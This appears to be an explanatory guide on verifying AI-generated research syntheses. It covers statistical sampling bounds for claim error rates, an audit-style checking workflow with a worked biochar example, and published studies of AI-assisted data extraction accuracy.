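Few AI reports would yield a sample with no errors anyway. At an error rate of 15%, about the rate of wrong-paper citations in Jeong's test, the chance that 30 random claims are all correct is less than 1%. Small samples are more useful for identifying bad reports. If five of the first ten random claims fail, the error rate is almost certainly above 22%.

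### Four failures in 30

If four of 30 claims fail, the best estimate of the error rate is 13.3%. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which four or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

sum over *k* = 0 to 4 of C(30, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(30 − *k*) = 0.05,

where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* claims from 30. The answer is 28.0%, which a spreadsheet gives as BETA.INV(0.95, 5, 26). This is the Clopper–Pearson method. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, explains that exact methods like this are more accurate than the usual approximation when the sample is small or the problem is rare.

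The guide applies the method where the sample is a small share of the total, such as less than 10%. Thirty claims are a quarter of a 120-claim report, so less remains unknown and the bound should be lower. If *D* of the 120 claims are wrong, the chance of exactly *k* failures in the sample is

C(*D*, *k*) × C(120 − *D*, 30 − *k*) / C(120, 30).

The chance of four or fewer failures is 5.4% if 31 of the 120 claims are wrong and 4.3% if 32 are. So at 95% confidence, at most 31 are wrong.

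| Failures in 30 | Best estimate | Upper bound, very long report | Upper bound, 120 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.5% | 9 claims (7.5%) |
| 1 | 3.3% | 14.9% | 16 claims (13.3%) |
| 2 | 6.7% | 19.5% | 21 claims (17.5%) |
| 3 | 10.0% | 23.9% | 26 claims (21.7%) |
| 4 | 13.3% | 28.0% | 31 claims (25.8%) |

The 31 include the four errors the reader has already found, so up to 27 of the 90 unchecked claims (30%) could also be wrong.

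These figures assume that the reader recognises every error. If she catches only 80% and finds no errors in a sample of 30 claims from a long report, she can't rule out an error rate of up to 11.9%, instead of 9.5%. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a fuller correction, developed for imperfect tests of herds, that also allows for false alarms.

### Key claims in full, the rest by sample

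A purely random sample can miss the claims that matter most. If a reader's conclusion depends on 12 of the 120 claims, a random sample of 30 has a 75% chance of missing any given one of them. Under *AS 2315*, auditors examine every item for which they can't accept the risk of sampling, and sample only from the others. A reader can do the same by checking all 12 key claims and a random 30 of the other 108.

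The sample bound then covers only those 108 claims. If all 30 sampled claims are right, the bound is 8 wrong claims out of 108 (7.4%). The reader has checked every key claim, so those need no bound, though she may have misjudged some. She should report the two results separately, because key claims are often more specific than the rest and may be wrong more often.

Neither check can find relevant papers that the synthesis left out. According to the auditing standard, an auditor can't find unrecorded debts by sampling the recorded ones and has to start from something else, such as later payments. Someone checking a literature synthesis can similarly start from a list of papers they already know.

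### A workflow in order of cost

Cheap checks should come first, because a bad result can make the expensive ones unnecessary.

| Step | What it can catch | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the references | Fabricated and retracted works | Several of the first ten don't exist, so the tool probably cited from memory |
| Test for known papers | Missing literature | Fewer than half appear, so the search needs repeating |
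| Read the cited passages | Wrong papers, wrong facts, plain overstatements | Five of the first ten random claims fail, or no important decision depends on the report |
| Read the full text | Lost conditions, weak methods, results reported elsewhere in the paper | Every key claim is settled |

Consider an invented report, with 120 claims and 40 references, on whether biochar, a charcoal made from crop waste, reduces nitrous oxide emissions from farmland. A soil scientist is using it to plan a three-year field trial whose design depends on 12 of the claims. Before she starts, she decides to copy the other 108 unchecked only if she is confident that fewer than 10% of them are wrong.

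She looks up the references at a minute each, which takes 40 minutes. One doesn't exist. It was the only source for one of her key claims, so she drops that claim.

Next she spends ten minutes searching the report for ten trials she knows, including small ones, and finds eight. Both missing trials found no reduction in emissions, so she spends another half hour searching a database for similar results and finds three more.

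The tool shows a passage for each citation. She reads the passages for the 11 remaining key claims and for 30 random others, which takes about two hours at three minutes each. (Participants in the CSIRO experiment took about half a minute per claim, but they were checking simple facts from popular articles.) One key claim fails. In the random sample, 23 claims pass, one fails and six are unsettled.

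The ten surviving key claims rest on six papers, which she reads in full in six hours. One claim is too broad because the trial measured emissions for only one season, so she narrows it. She also spends 50 minutes checking five of the six unsettled claims against their papers. Four pass and one fails. She can't get the paper for the sixth.

The random sample therefore has two failures and one unknown. Up to 19 of the 108 claims (18%) could be wrong if the unknown claim is right, and up to 23 (21%) if it is wrong. Both figures are well above her limit, so getting the last paper wouldn't change her decision. She uses the key claims that passed her checks and treats the rest as leads to check before citing. If reading passages catches only about 80% of errors, the true error rate could be as high as 27%, which is another reason not to copy the rest unchecked.

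*AS 2315* also has auditors consider the cause of each error. If both of her failures were percentages that the tool had copied from the wrong group in a trial, she would have good reason to check any other percentage she wants to use.

The whole process takes a little over ten hours, including six spent on the papers behind her key claims. Looking up all 120 claims in their papers would take 20 hours at ten minutes each. A colleague who only wants an overview could stop after the first two steps, which take less than an hour and a half.

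### How systematic reviewers check

Teams that write systematic reviews have long done this kind of checking. During data extraction, they copy each study's methods and results into a table. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later, and Kitchenham and colleagues warn that a wrong effect size can distort the combined result without anyone noticing. They advise reviewers to ask AI tools for a quotation or page reference with every value.

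In double extraction, two people fill in the table independently and then resolve their differences. Cochrane requires this for outcome data and considers it highly desirable for study characteristics, so its reviewers also check most carefully where errors would cause the most harm. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, applies the same principle to AI output.

Double extraction reduces errors but leaves many uncorrected. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues had 100 participants extract data on side effects from randomised trials. Cross-checking lowered the per-study error rate from 65% to 45% for drug trials and from 60% to 40% for other trials. A faster method is for one person to extract the data and another to verify it. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*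 describes an older comparison in which double extraction took 49 minutes longer than this method and produced significantly fewer errors, but the combined results of the meta-analyses hardly differed.

### Elicit's drafts in a ketogenic-diet review

Gawelczyk, Chycki and colleagues (2026) used the AI tool Elicit to extract data for their review, *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*. Elicit drafted 325 fields from 13 studies, which made up 15 entries because two studies appeared twice. Two reviewers independently checked every field against the papers.

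They found three errors, each in a different entry. Elicit had reported the size of one group as the size of the whole study, the lower end of a confidence interval as the effect, and a value from before the diet as the value after it. The error rate is 20% per entry (3/15) but only 0.9% per field (3/325), because each entry has about 22 fields and counts as wrong if any of them is wrong.

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports a similar gap. Human checkers changed at least one field in 31 of the 68 records that a language model had drafted. That is 46% of the records, but each record had 13 coded fields, so the error rate per field could be as low as 3.5%.

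The 0.9% error rate is encouraging, but all three errors were in numbers, which matter most in a meta-analysis. The error rate for numerical fields alone must therefore be higher. The two reviewers also disagreed on exactly three fields. If those were the fields Elicit got wrong, each error had got past one of the reviewers, and a single checker might have missed some of them.

The third limit is that the result can't be tied to a specific model, because Elicit chose among several models from OpenAI and Anthropic for each task and didn't show users which one it had used. Gawelczyk and colleagues could therefore report only the model families and the dates. Another team using Elicit today can't tell whether the 0.9% applies to them.

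### Errors and time in tests of AI with human checking

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared human-only extraction with extraction drafted by Claude and verified by one person. It is the largest recent comparison, covering 9,341 data elements from 63 studies in six ongoing reviews. The AI-assisted data were wrong in 9.0% of cases and the human-only data in 11.0%. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% with AI and 2.7% without. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the team found it hard to track time consistently.

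Most errors in both groups were missing items. Someone who checks only what the AI has filled in will overlook these, so the blanks need checking too. The models were Claude 2.1 to 3.5, and newer ones probably write better drafts, but the result still shows that one human check leaves many errors.

*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a smaller pilot test that supports the same conclusion. Two medical researchers each did 360 extraction tasks, half of them with AI drafts. Accuracy was 85% with the drafts and 80% without, and the average time per task fell from 114 to 83 seconds. Participants said that even imperfect drafts helped them find the right place in the paper.

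Links to evidence may save more time when the task is to judge a paper's claims. In *FactReview* (2026), ten master's and PhD students reviewed papers with or without a program's report on each paper's claims and the evidence for them. They identified an average of 9.4 known issues per paper in 25 minutes with the reports, compared with 5.6 in 96 minutes without them. The times exclude generating the reports, and finding problems in a paper is a different task from checking a synthesis.

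*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with five experienced reviewers and papers on mpox. Tasks took 7.9 minutes less on average with AI, but with only 20 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Reported accuracy was 100% with and without AI.

That perfect score was wrong. Challener and O’Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, checked the trial's public data and found errors in an entry scored as accurate. A participant had given a study's start date as April instead of August, although the right month is in the study's title, and had misdescribed its 309 cases as vaccinated patients. The model had also received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, which cut off some or all of the results in both of the original research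 articles. One participant had summarised the same paper twice, which probably made the second, AI-assisted attempt faster. Nobody could have found these problems if Ishikane and colleagues had published only their averages.

Seeing the AI's answer first may also make a checker less alert. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a 2026 review, two reviewers finished their own extraction before comparing it with Claude's. A reader of a synthesis can similarly read the source passage and write down what it shows before looking at the claim.

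### Shared audits

Few readers will spend hours checking a report, but a university library, journal or independent evaluator could draw a random sample of claims from a tool's reports, check them against the full text of the sources and publish the results. Checking 300 claims at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. If 200 readers would otherwise have checked 30 claims each, the audit would save them 1,000 hours.

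If 36 of the 300 claims fail, the error rate is 12%, with a range of about 9% to 16%. That is much more precise than a reader could get from a sample of 30. The auditor should take one claim from each of 300 reports instead of 100 claims from each of three, because a few unusual reports could otherwise dominate the result. A reader who relies on the audit can skip the random sample but still has to check the key claims, because the 12% is an average.

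An audit also has to be open to checking. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI tools that write up medical appointments, is a useful example. Language models found and verified the errors, and each published finding includes quotations from the evidence so anyone can check it. Human checkers upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings (95%, with an uncertainty range of 77% to 99%).

Human checkers may miss errors. According to a preprint from a company in the field, unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while the company's automatic reviewer found them in 24.4%. The company has an interest in that result, but an auditor should still plant some known errors in the sample and report how many the checkers catch.

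Published results for Elicit show why audits also need common definitions. Elicit cites a randomised trial in which its hallucination rate was 1.0% across 5,100 data points, the same as for experienced reviewers. That measure may leave out missing data, the most common error in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues also compared completeness. Elicit extracted more than the human reviewer in 29.3% of cases and the same in 20.7%, but in the other half its data matched only partly or deviated. These results and the 0.9% from the ketogenic-diet review could all be correct, because each team counted something different.

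### When an audit expires

An audit's results apply to one version of a tool on one kind of material, so the audit should list the date, the model, the field and the type of claim. A new model is the most obvious reason to stop relying on an old audit. Companies can change models without notice, but an auditor who checks a few dozen new claims every month would notice a large change sooner than one who publishes a big study every two years.

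A result can also fail to carry over to another field or type of question. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, found that an AI tool got 9% of its extractions wrong for patient characteristics and 25% wrong for costs.

A reader who suspects that an audit is out of date can check 20 new claims chosen at random. If the error rate is still 12%, six or more claims will fail less than 3% of the time, so a result that high would be a strong sign that the audit no longer applies. A lower count is weak reassurance, because even if the error rate had doubled to 24%, six or more claims would fail only about a third of the time.
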